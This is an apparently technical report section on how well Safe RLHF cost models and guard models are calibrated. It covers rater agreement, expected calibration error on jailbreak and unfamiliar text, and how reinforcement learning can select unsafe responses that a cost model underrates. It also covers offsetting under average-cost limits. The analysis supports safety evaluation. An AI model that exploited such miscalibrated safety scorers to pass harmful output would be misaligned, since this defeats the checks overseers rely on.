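Dai and colleagues report 66.53% agreement on safety, alongside 69.00% on helpfulness and 61.65% on a single overall preference. Given that grouping, the safety figure probably measures agreement on rankings, not on safe-or-unsafe labels. This matters because agreement on labels limits how accurate a cost model can appear.

Suppose a share $q$ of raters would call a response unsafe. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while the best possible sign matches one rater's label with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. If raters agree at an average rate $a$ of at least one half, the highest achievable sign accuracy lies in this range:

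$$a\;\le\;\text{highest sign accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The upper end applies when all responses are equally disputed, and the lower end when raters are unanimous about some responses and evenly split on the rest. For the 81.68% agreement on safety labels in BeaverTails, the range is 82% to 90%. The 90% ceiling estimated earlier therefore holds only if disagreement is spread evenly. If disagreement is concentrated in a minority of hard cases, a cost model that matches 82% of single raters' labels may already have the best possible signs.

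For 66.53%, the range is 67% to 79%. The published accuracies of the Safe RLHF cost models, from 85% to 96%, are all above that range. This is another reason to think the 66.53% figure refers to rankings, although labels that combined several raters' votes could also explain the gap.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. The annotation firm that worked with Dai and colleagues started with about 200 candidates and kept 70, who had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers in a test. The researchers then checked a sample of at least 10% of each batch and required 90% agreement. This screening and checking makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes the zero point depend on the researchers' reading of the guidelines. Raters chosen less selectively might disagree more often.

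The checklist can bias errors toward unsafe labels. If a rater wrongly ticks each of the 14 categories 1% of the time, independently, then 13% of safe responses get at least one tick and are therefore labeled unsafe. With the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, it would be 17%. Missing one category matters less when a response is harmful in several ways, because any other tick still gives it an unsafe label.

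Rater errors shift a cost model's zero point only when they are more common in one direction than the other. Suppose raters wrongly label 13% of safe responses unsafe but make no mistakes on unsafe ones. They would then label a kind of response unsafe 50% of the time when it is truly unsafe only 43% of the time, and a cost model fitted to their labels would place its zero at that kind of response.

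### Why a majority label hides disagreement

Annotation teams often ask several people to judge a response and keep the majority verdict. The table shows how often a panel drawn at random from a large pool would judge a response unsafe.

| Raters in the pool who say unsafe | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |

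A cost model trained on the majority verdicts of five-person panels would predict 16% where 30% of raters object. Its score would be −1.6 instead of −0.8, so the sign would not change, but the probability would understate the disagreement. Measuring ECE on the same kind of majority label would not reveal this, because 16% is the correct frequency for panel verdicts.

When the rater pool is almost evenly split on a response, the majority label is unstable. If 45% of the pool would call a response unsafe, two randomly drawn panels of five would reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time, so marking the cost model's sign as right or wrong on that response is little better than tossing a coin.

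Discussion can hide disagreement in the same way. Pandit and colleagues had annotators label overlapping sets of examples independently, then settle their differences by consensus. The final labels are consistent, but they do not record which examples the annotators disagreed about. An evaluator who wants to study borderline cases should keep the votes from before discussion.

### Comparing scores with the share of raters

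An evaluator who has individual votes can test whether the sigmoid of the score matches the share of raters who call a response unsafe. The simplest method is to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) as usual, but with vote shares in place of labels. This works even with one vote per response, because the errors of single votes average out within a large group of responses.

However, averaging over a group can hide large errors on individual responses. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of raters will object to each of 100 responses. No rater objects to 50 of them, and 60% of raters object to each of the other 50. The average is 30%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on the group, but it is off by 30 percentage points on every response and gives half of them the wrong sign.

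Two or more votes per response make it possible to measure this error. Let $p_i$ be the prediction for response $i$, $m_i$ the number of independent votes and $s_i$ the share of them that are "unsafe". The average squared distance from the pool's true share is estimated by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(p_i-s_i)^2-\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{m_i-1}\right]$$

The subtracted part removes the error expected from having only a few votes. In the example, the result would average 0.09, whose square root is 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Individual terms can be negative, so the estimate is useful only when averaged over many responses. A single response remains very uncertain even with five votes. If two of the five are "unsafe", the 95% interval for the share of the whole pool that would vote "unsafe" runs from 12% to 77%.

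The evaluator should also report sign accuracy separately for unanimous and divided votes, because errors on unanimous responses are hard to attribute to differences of opinion. Lambert and colleagues take a similar approach to rankings. They note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%, so they build pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason. For a cost model, testing only clear cases would raise the highest achievable accuracy but leave out many of the responses whose cost should be near zero.

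### Severity and disagreement

A label with more than two classes keeps some of the detail that a safe-or-unsafe label loses. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues divide unsafe responses into three levels of harm. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and calls for official or professional intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and is long-lasting.

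Their own guard model separated safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy but was less accurate at distinguishing levels of harm. It correctly identified 47% of responses with minor harm, 85% with moderate harm and 64% with severe harm. Minor harm is the level closest to safe, so its low figure may partly reflect an unclear boundary between the two. Some of the errors could instead be minor harms classified as moderate, which would not affect a safe-or-unsafe decision.

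Severity and disagreement are different, though. Raters may all agree that an insult does minor harm, yet split over whether a chemistry answer is a serious danger or ordinary textbook material. To identify disputed responses, an evaluator needs a class based on votes, such as responses that 20% to 80% of raters consider unsafe. If a cost model's probabilities match the share of raters who consider each response unsafe, these responses should score between about −1.4 and +1.4. A score of +6 for a disputed response would be a calibration error even if a narrow majority of raters agreed with its sign.

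## Calibration error on unfamiliar prompts and responses

No study seems to have measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Safe RLHF cost model against safety labels, on familiar or unfamiliar text. The closest evidence comes mostly from guard models, which classify the same kinds of responses as safe or unsafe.

### What carries over from guard models

A guard model is usually a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues take the raw scores that the model gives those two words as its next token, and convert them to a probability:

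$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}=\sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}})$$

The difference between a guard model's two raw scores works like a cost score, with zero as the cutoff between safe and unsafe. Guard models can therefore fail in the same ways as cost models. For example, their scores can be too extreme, or zero can be the wrong cutoff.

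The size of the errors carries over less well, partly because developers train guard models on their own lists of harms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model as a safety classifier in *Reasoning's Razor*. It matched 64% of Safe RLHF labels when it wrote out its reasoning first and 66% when it did not. The cost models that Dai and colleagues trained on Safe RLHF labels matched about 86%. Guard models also usually have no ranking term to distort their probabilities.

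### Guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues published their measurements in October 2024, so the results apply to an older generation of guard models. They tested nine models, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. The main results on responses come from four of those benchmarks, including a balanced sample of 2,000 from the Safe RLHF test data. They used the confidence-based version of ECE, which can miss a shared offset.

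| Guard model | ECE on Safe RLHF | Average ECE, four response sets | Average after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 9.4% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 14.5% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard | 23.3% | 18.8% | 18.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 25.6% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Llama Guard | 24.4% | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 25.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 25.3% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
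| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 30.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 19.4% | 28.0% | 26.2% |

All nine models except MD-Judge and the two Aegis models tended to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE on confidence equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The ECE therefore can't exceed the error rate, and equals it only when the model is certain of every verdict. Llama Guard 3 misclassified about 27% of the Safe RLHF responses and had an ECE of 25%, which implies an average confidence of nearly 99%. Its probabilities were therefore almost no help in identifying which verdicts were wrong.

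Llama Guard 3 missed 36% of the unsafe responses in this sample and flagged 18% of the safe ones. The two earlier Llama Guard models also missed more than they wrongly flagged. The Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged more than it missed in the tests by Pandit and colleagues, so even the direction of the error isn't consistent across these results.

### Jailbreaks and a puzzle in the numbers

ECE was higher on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, after attackers rewrote them to get past safety training. It ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% across the six guard models that can classify prompts. On the responses to those prompts, ECE averaged 20.3% across the nine models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacks change the prompts more than they change the responses.

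The most striking case is WildGuard, which had an ECE of 34.9% on these prompts despite an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%. Overconfidence can't explain that ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of prompts. WildGuard would have to be underconfident, with an average confidence of at most 75% in its correct verdicts.

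They also tried a correction that shifts every WildGuard score toward "unsafe" by about 5.3. If all the prompts were harmful, as HarmBench's ordinary prompts are, this would have made every correct verdict almost certain and brought ECE below 14%, but ECE fell only to 26.2%. The F1 and ECE figures therefore probably don't describe the same set of predictions.

Llama Guard 3 had a similar mismatch on BeaverTails, with an ECE of 32.3% but an error rate of only about 27%. The ECE figures are good evidence that guard models were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar text, but the exact values may not be reliable.

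### The same guard model with different chatbots

Liu and colleagues also split the jailbreak responses by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. The gap between these two is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be, since there were only 33 to 69 responses per chatbot.

All nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0% on responses from GPT-4. The attacks had mostly failed, and GPT-4's plain refusals were easy to classify. An evaluator who tested a cost model only on refusals could get an equally good result without learning how the model scores answers that partly comply. Evaluators who report a cost model's ECE should therefore name the chatbot that wrote the responses and state what share of them were unsafe.

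### What temperature scaling fixed

For each guard model, Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. Average ECE on responses fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine models. It rose by 3.1 points for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. After scaling, every model's average ECE on responses was still at least 14%.

A temperature fitted on more similar data worked better. Fitting it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on that dataset's test responses from 11.1% to 8.6%, whereas the XSTest temperature had raised it to 13.0%. A developer who doesn't know what users will send can't count on this improvement, because it requires labels for similar text.

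Contextual calibration, the correction that moved WildGuard's scores, can change a verdict, unlike temperature scaling, and it needs no labels. It measures the model's bias by having it classify a blank input, then subtracts that input's cost score from every score. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank exchange a 98.8% chance of being safe, which is a score of −4.4, so the method adds 4.4 to all its scores.

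For responses, this effectively treats a blank answer as borderline between safe and unsafe. But a blank answer is harmless, so its score should be well below zero. The method raised average ECE on responses for seven of the nine guard models, including Llama Guard 3 (from 24.0% to 30.6%). It did help Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, where the model had missed 46% of unsafe responses and its scores needed to shift towards "unsafe". A developer could not have known from the blank input which datasets needed that shift.

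### Scoring the prompt in place of the response

In another test, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. On a cost scale, these are roughly −0.5 and +1.6, so changing only the prompt changed the sign of the score.

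Prompts alone can predict safety labels fairly well. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) built simple scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. On the full PKU-SafeRLHF data, scores computed only from the prompt separated safe from unsafe responses with an area under the curve of 0.74 to 0.83. When the test used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt, the area fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance.

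A cost model that relies only on prompts could look well calibrated on an ordinary held-out test. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and draw unsafe responses 80% of the time, while the other half draw them 20% of the time. A model that predicts an 80% chance of an unsafe response for every prompt in the first half and 20% for every prompt in the second has 80% sign accuracy and an ECE of zero. If a new chatbot receives the same prompts but refuses every harmful request and answers the others safely, the model still flags half the responses, and its sign accuracy drops to 50%.

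An easy check is to score the same refusal after several hundred different prompts. Every score should be below zero. The matched pairs in Kadadekar's test serve the same purpose with real responses, if the evaluator checks that the two scores in each pair fall on opposite sides of zero.

### Shifting the prompt, the response or both

LeVine and colleagues separated the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. They took a reward model that scores summaries of English texts and translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

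| Prompt | Responses | Ranking accuracy | ECE on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses did more damage than changing the prompts, whether by translating them or by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. As more of the response was garbled, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, which made calibration worse. With heavier garbling, confidence fell too, and ECE ended up lower than on the original text. By then the model was close to guessing and its confidence was correspondingly low, so a low ECE on very strange text is no reason to trust the model's verdicts. It's also unclear whether the original preference labels still apply to summaries that have become nonsense.

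ECE on pairs can't show whether both scores in a pair moved together, but a second experiment gives some evidence that they did. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text with the energy score:

$$-\log\big(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}\big)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the raw scores of the two responses. The energy score changes when both rise or fall together. It distinguished pairs of translated summaries from pairs of English ones with an area under the curve of 73%. If energy scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. Changes in the gap between $r_1$ and $r_2$ could account for some of the shift, but a shift that large would be a serious problem for any rule with a fixed cutoff at zero.

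The same four-way design would work for a cost model, with safety labels in place of preferences. The evaluator would fit a separate intercept for each combination of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. Similar intercepts would mean that a score of zero corresponds to about the same probability of being unsafe in all four combinations. If the overall ECE changed but the intercepts didn't, the cause could be a change in the spread of the scores, which doesn't affect their signs.

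### A safety reward model on unfamiliar rules

Among models with recent calibration figures, the one most similar to a cost model comes from *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with both a ranking loss and a loss on safety labels, as in Safe RLHF. Unlike a cost model, it also reads a written safety policy, which a developer can change. Most of its ranking data compares the same response under a strict and a lenient version of a rule, so it doesn't test quite the same conflict between labels and comparisons as the one in Safe RLHF.

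Jiang and colleagues report smooth expected calibration error (smooth ECE), which uses a smoothed curve instead of bins. The training data included examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix but none from CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual policies, such as rules for a game developer or a public prosecutor.

| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 16.9% |
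| ShieldGemma | 9.2% | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 11.0% | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| Configurable model, no added data | 5.6% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| With strict and lenient rules | 4.9% | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| With new and deleted rules as well | 1.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

The full model's error on CoSApien was less than half that of the guard models, but more than four times its own error on BeaverTails. Some of the increase may be due to chance, since 200 responses give a noisy estimate. However, every model in the table did worse on CoSApien than on either of the other datasets.

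Jiang and colleagues credit most of the improvement in calibration to the strict and lenient rules, but their figures support this only on WildGuardMix. On CoSApien, adding those rules lowered the error by 1.8 points, and then adding the new and deleted rules lowered it by another 4.7. Their separate effects are uncertain because the two kinds of data were added in only one order, but training on new and deleted rules seems to have helped more with unfamiliar rules.

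The model also often kept applying rules it had learned after they were deleted from its policy. Under a strict policy, it classified 84% of BeaverTails responses that broke one rule as unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered this to 72%, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it to 14%. An ordinary cost model has no written policy to edit, so a developer with different rules needs new labels to move its zero point.

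### One cut on many datasets

Chegini and colleagues do not report ECE, but they show how much the results of a single cut can vary between datasets. The table gives the results for their fine-tuned Llama classifier on five sets of responses. For the first two columns of figures, the classifier wrote out its reasoning before classifying each response, and they used a cut of 50%, which corresponds to a cost of zero. For the last two, they raised the cut on each dataset until at most 1% of safe responses counted as unsafe.

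| Responses | False alarm rate at 50% | Recall at 50% | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 9% | 55% | 6% | 21% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 71% | 8% | 31% |
| XSTest | 18% | 97% | 0% | 78% |
| Safe RLHF | 24% | 53% | 2% | 13% |
| HarmBench | 44% | 89% | 0% | 21% |

At the same threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 9% to 44%. A developer who had checked the classifier only on WildGuard responses would have badly underestimated the rate on HarmBench. Different labelling rules probably explain part of the range, but the developer has to deal with the false alarms whatever their cause.

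Reasoning made a strict threshold almost useless because it pushed the scores of the classifier's mistakes to the extremes. In one example, the predicted chance that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the classifier reasoned. A threshold high enough to exclude many errors like that would also exclude most of the unsafe responses. A cost model doesn't write out reasoning, but if its false alarms score +8, raising the threshold from 0 to +2 won't remove them either.

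These recall figures are also the best achievable on each dataset, because Chegini and colleagues set the threshold using the false alarm rate on the dataset they are testing. A threshold chosen on other data could give a false alarm rate above or below the 1% target.

Some developers set a threshold using only harmless examples. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) monitors a group of neurons that respond to aggressive text and intervenes when their activity exceeds a threshold, chosen so that only 1% of non-aggressive validation texts exceed it. This controls false alarms on similar text but doesn't show how much harmful text stays below the threshold. The Safe RLHF row above shows how little a threshold with 1% false alarms can catch.

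Harmless examples alone may not determine which direction on a scale means "safe". Kadadekar scored responses by their similarity to the average safe response. If safe responses have an average similarity of 0.80, unsafe ones could average 0.75 or 0.85, and the safe examples would look the same in both cases. On two datasets with human labels, the area under the curve was between 0.46 and 0.55, so the score barely separated safe from unsafe responses and sometimes ranked them slightly backwards. On a third, with labels from a jury of language models, it was between 0.36 and 0.41, so unsafe responses usually scored higher than safe ones.

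Adding an average unsafe response as a second reference point raised the area to between 0.59 and 0.79, and 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses were enough to recover most of that gain. When Kadadekar fitted this improved score on one dataset and tested it on another, the area was above chance in all 24 cases but never higher than 0.70. He chose the cutoffs separately for each dataset and warns against reusing them elsewhere. His scores are much cruder than a trained cost model, so his numbers don't carry over to one, but a cost model also needs both safe and unsafe labelled responses.

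### When researchers reuse a cost model as a judge

Researchers sometimes use the released Beaver cost model to grade other chatbots, often on text quite unlike the model's training data. In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) rewrote school maths problems to include violence, fraud and other harmful themes, then used the cost model to score each step of the solutions. They added up the scores for each solution, averaged these totals for each type of harm, and described an average below zero as safe.

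Zero means something different for a sum of step scores than for a single step. Four harmless steps at −3 each and one harmful step at +5 add up to −7, so the solution counts as safe even though one step scores well above zero. If one unsafe step makes a solution unsafe, the highest step score is a better guide than the sum.

Summing the step scores also gives the wrong probability for the whole solution. A step that scores −2.2 has about a 10% chance of being unsafe. If a solution has ten such steps and their chances are independent, it has a 65% chance of containing at least one unsafe step. But the scores sum to −22, which the sigmoid converts to a chance of 1 in 3.6 billion.

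Summing step scores also rewards length. If each step scores −1, a chatbot that spreads the same mild content over eight steps gets a total of −8, while one that uses four steps gets −4. Any constant error per step adds up too. The cost model was trained on whole responses, so a single line of arithmetic is unfamiliar input. If that raises each step's score by 1 point, the total for an eight-step solution is 8 points too high.

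Dividing a response's score by its length is safer because it keeps the sign, but it changes the probability. A score of 6 implies a 99.8% chance that the response is unsafe, but dividing it by 100 words gives 0.06, which implies 51%. Dividing by length can also change the sign of an average over several responses. For example, a 400-word response with a score of +8 and a 50-word response with a score of −2 average +3, but their scores per 100 words are +2 and −4, which average −1.

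Basu and colleagues also had six students judge solutions to 200 of the problems. The majority called 50% of the solutions safe with the new method, up from 40.5% without it. These votes support the claim that the method helps, but they don't validate a cut at zero, because the main results summarize the votes and the cost scores separately. Matching each vote to the same solution's cost score would test the cut directly. The evaluator could also score each solution whole, as in the cost model's training, to see how much of any disagreement came from adding up the step scores.

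## What reinforcement learning does to the sign

On the evaluation prompts that Dai and colleagues used, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful before Safe RLHF and 2.45% after three rounds of it. The cost model now has to score a very different set of responses. Unsafe responses are rarer, and training has favoured responses with low scores, including unsafe ones that the cost model scores too low. These two effects change in different ways what a score of zero means.

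### When unsafe responses become rarer

Suppose that only the base rate changed, so the remaining unsafe responses have the same spread of scores as the original unsafe ones, and the safe responses have the same spread as the original safe ones. Write $\pi$ for the base rate and $f$ for how common a score is within each class. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a response with score $C$ is unsafe:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid C)}{P(\text{safe}\mid C)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f(C\mid\text{unsafe})}{f(C\mid\text{safe})}$$

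Only the base-rate term changes, falling about 45-fold from 1.13 to 0.025. If half of the responses scoring zero were unsafe before training, about 2% would be unsafe afterwards. The score that corresponds to a 50% chance of being unsafe would rise from 0 to 3.8, the natural logarithm of 45. Recalibration could correct this by lowering the intercept by the same amount.

Precision would fall sharply. The table assumes that the third-round cost model's sign accuracy of 85.88% applied equally to safe and unsafe responses.

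| | 53.08% of responses unsafe | 2.45% of responses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 52% | 16% |
| Flagged responses that are unsafe | 87% | 13% |
| Passed responses that are unsafe | 16% | 0.4% |
| Sign accuracy of the cost model | 86% | 86% |
| Sign accuracy of passing everything | 47% | 97.55% |

At the lower base rate, passing every response would beat the cost model on sign accuracy. Raising the cost model's cutoff to 3.8 would bring its accuracy to about 98%, if the scores in the two classes form bell curves of equal width, but recall would drop from 86% to 24%. A developer who considers a miss 45 times as bad as a false alarm should leave the cutoff at zero, because flagging is then the better choice for any response with more than a 1 in 46 chance of being unsafe.

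### When training selects responses by their score

Reinforcement learning removes the unsafe responses with high scores. Suppose a well-calibrated cost model scores 45% of a chatbot's responses at −2.2, 10% at 0 and 45% at +2.2, so that 10%, 50% and 90% of the responses in these groups, respectively, are unsafe. Training then changes how common each response is based only on its score. Responses at −2.2 become ten times more common relative to those at 0, which become ten times more common relative to those at +2.2.

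Unsafe responses fall from 50% to 12% of all responses. The last column of the table shows the result. The middle column shows an equally large fall in which only the base rate changed.

| | Original chatbot | Only the base rate changed | Selection by score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that are unsafe | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Unsafe among those scoring 0 | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Unsafe among those scoring −2.2 | 10% | 1.4% | 10% |
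| Unsafe responses that score −2.2 | 9% | 9% | 83% |
| Unsafe and scoring −2.2, out of all responses | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

Selecting responses by score alone leaves the cost model calibrated, because it never favours one response over another with the same score. A score of zero still corresponds to a 50% chance that the response is unsafe. But recall falls sharply, because the model classifies most of the remaining unsafe responses as safe. A developer who checked only calibration would miss this. One who assumed that only the base rate had changed would lower the intercept when it was already right.

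Real training also takes helpfulness into account, and this can damage calibration as well. For a fixed multiplier λ, the policy that maximises the Safe RLHF objective gives a response the probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{R(y,x)-\lambda\,C(y,x)}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Among responses with the same cost, the formula gives more weight to those with a higher helpfulness reward $R$. If someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one, so the share of unsafe responses at a given cost can rise.

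Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1. With λ at 1, lowering a response's cost by one point multiplies its probability in this formula by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They trained for only three or four passes over the prompts in each round, so the chatbot would not have come near this optimum. Still, the penalty is weak protection against an unsafe response whose predicted cost is a few points too low.

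Training can also make rare responses common. Suppose the original chatbot gave one kind of evasive but harmful answer once in 100,000 responses. The cost model could underestimate the cost of such answers by 10 points without any visible effect on its test results. If training reinforces these answers, they could make up a large share of the chatbot's output.

Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as what happens when a reward model's score keeps rising while human-judged quality stagnates or falls. They attribute it to policy shift and prove that more comparisons from the starting policy may not help. A reward model too simple to fit human judgments everywhere will fit them best on the kinds of responses that are common in its training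 data, and the trained policy may produce other kinds.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the ranking accuracy of separate reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO) under this kind of shift. DPO trains a policy on comparisons and treats the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. Both were less accurate on unfamiliar datasets, but the implicit reward lost more accuracy. It was also less accurate than a separate reward model on new responses from a chatbot that had already gone through preference training. Dropping the separate model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although these tests measure only rankings and can't be used to find where a model's zero lies.

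### Why a falling cost score is weak evidence

*BeaverTails* plots cost scores for Alpaca-7B's responses before and after Safe RLHF. The whole distribution shifts towards lower costs. The same fixed cost model produced both sets of scores and supplied the cost signal in training. Scores would fall if the chatbot had become safer, if it had learned to produce unsafe responses that the cost model scores too low, or both. The plot therefore confirms that the optimisation worked but cannot show whether the signs are still right.

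Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting new labels on the latest chatbot's responses in each round and training a new cost model on them. If the first chatbot had learned to exploit an error in the first cost model, the second round's labels could expose the error. Their unified cost model is also better for evaluating the chatbots than the first-round model alone.

But the third-round labels cover responses from the second chatbot. The third chatbot came afterwards, so no cost model, including the unified one, learned from its responses. Crowdworkers labeled its answers for the final evaluation, which produced the 2.45% figure. Matching those labels to the unified model's scores for the same answers would test the sign directly on the third chatbot, but Dai and colleagues report the labels and scores separately.

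A chatbot trained against a Safe RLHF cost model should score mostly below zero on it, whether or not its answers are safe, because the training selects for low scores. But in the expert audit by Pandit and colleagues, the cost model flagged 91% of such a chatbot's responses. This is another reason to suspect that the conversion to a 0-to-1 scale moved the cutoff.

### Cost limits and offsetting

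Dai and colleagues limited average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The stricter limit gives some protection against a misplaced zero. If every score is 2 points too low, a policy with a measured average of −3 has a corrected average of −1, which still meets a limit of 0. Selection can use up this margin, because it can make scores too low by an amount nobody has measured.

The limit also permits very different amounts of harm, depending on how far the scores are from zero. The table assumes that all safe responses have one score, all unsafe responses have another, and every score has the correct sign.

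| Score of safe responses | Score of unsafe responses | Unsafe share allowed at a limit of 0 | Unsafe share allowed at a limit of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +10 | 33% | 13% |
| −5 | +5 | 50% | 20% |
| −10 | +5 | 67% | 47% |

If the average cost must be at most −3 and unsafe responses cost +5, lowering the cost of safe responses from −5 to −10 more than doubles the share of unsafe responses allowed, without making anyone safer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two responses that cost −10 and +5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

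Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts only the positive part of each cost. If two responses have costs of −10 and +5, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises from −2.5 to 2.5. RePO raises λ, up to a fixed ceiling, whenever any response in the batch scores above zero, and never lowers it. In one experiment, they started with a chatbot whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses scored above zero. Further training with a limit on the average cost didn't reduce the number of unsafe responses, but training with RePO did.

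RePO makes the sign of each individual score more important, because it trains responses that score at or below zero only for helpfulness. It therefore doesn't penalise an unsafe response that scores −0.1, whereas Safe RLHF would still favour an alternative that scores −5. Offsets of +2 on one topic and −2 on another also no longer cancel out.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two other replacements for the limit on average cost: HC-RLHF, which is meant to guarantee safety with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents HC-RLHF and notes that Safe RLHF cannot guarantee that a trained chatbot meets even its average limit. If a method measures harm with a learned cost model, a guarantee about the model's scores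 does not extend to safety labels.

### Comparing two judges before and after training

Peng and colleagues evaluated their chatbots with a Safe RLHF cost model and with GPT-4. The two models mostly rated responses to different prompts, so the gap between their ratings means little by itself. A change in the gap after training is more informative. The last column gives the odds of a "safe" rating from the cost model divided by the odds from GPT-4.

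| Chatbot | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | 2.5 |
| After SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% | 2.9 |
| After Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | 9.2 |
| After RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | 9.5 |

SACPO is a variant of DPO, so it doesn't use a cost model's scores as a training signal. The ratio hardly changed after SACPO but more than tripled after the two methods that use those scores. Selection for underrated responses would produce this pattern. With a smaller Llama model, the ratio started at 2.5 and rose to 3.5 after SACPO, 3.9 after Safe RLHF and 4.9 after RePO. The order was the same, but the differences were much smaller.

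The pattern could also come from the prompts. If GPT-4's set contained more difficult requests, a chatbot could improve greatly on the cost model's set and less on GPT-4's. Having both judges score the same responses would rule out this explanation. Even so, both judges rated RePO's chatbots better than Safe RLHF's, which is good evidence that counting only positive costs reduced harm.

### A safety judge under training pressure

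No published study appears to use independent labels to track a Safe RLHF cost model's signs through training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The study trained versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one minus that probability as the reward on harmful prompts and discouraging refusals on other prompts. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step.

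Jev was well calibrated before training, with an ECE of 1.4% on a human-labelled test set. But it judged 30 of the set's 267 harmful responses safe with at least 93% confidence, which corresponds to a cost score of −2.6 or lower. It never flagged a harmless response as harmful with equal confidence. Training could exploit a cost model with this pattern by favouring harmful responses that the model confidently scores as safe.

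Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, judged responses during training without affecting the reward. Lee and colleagues used these verdicts to track the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, both as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts.

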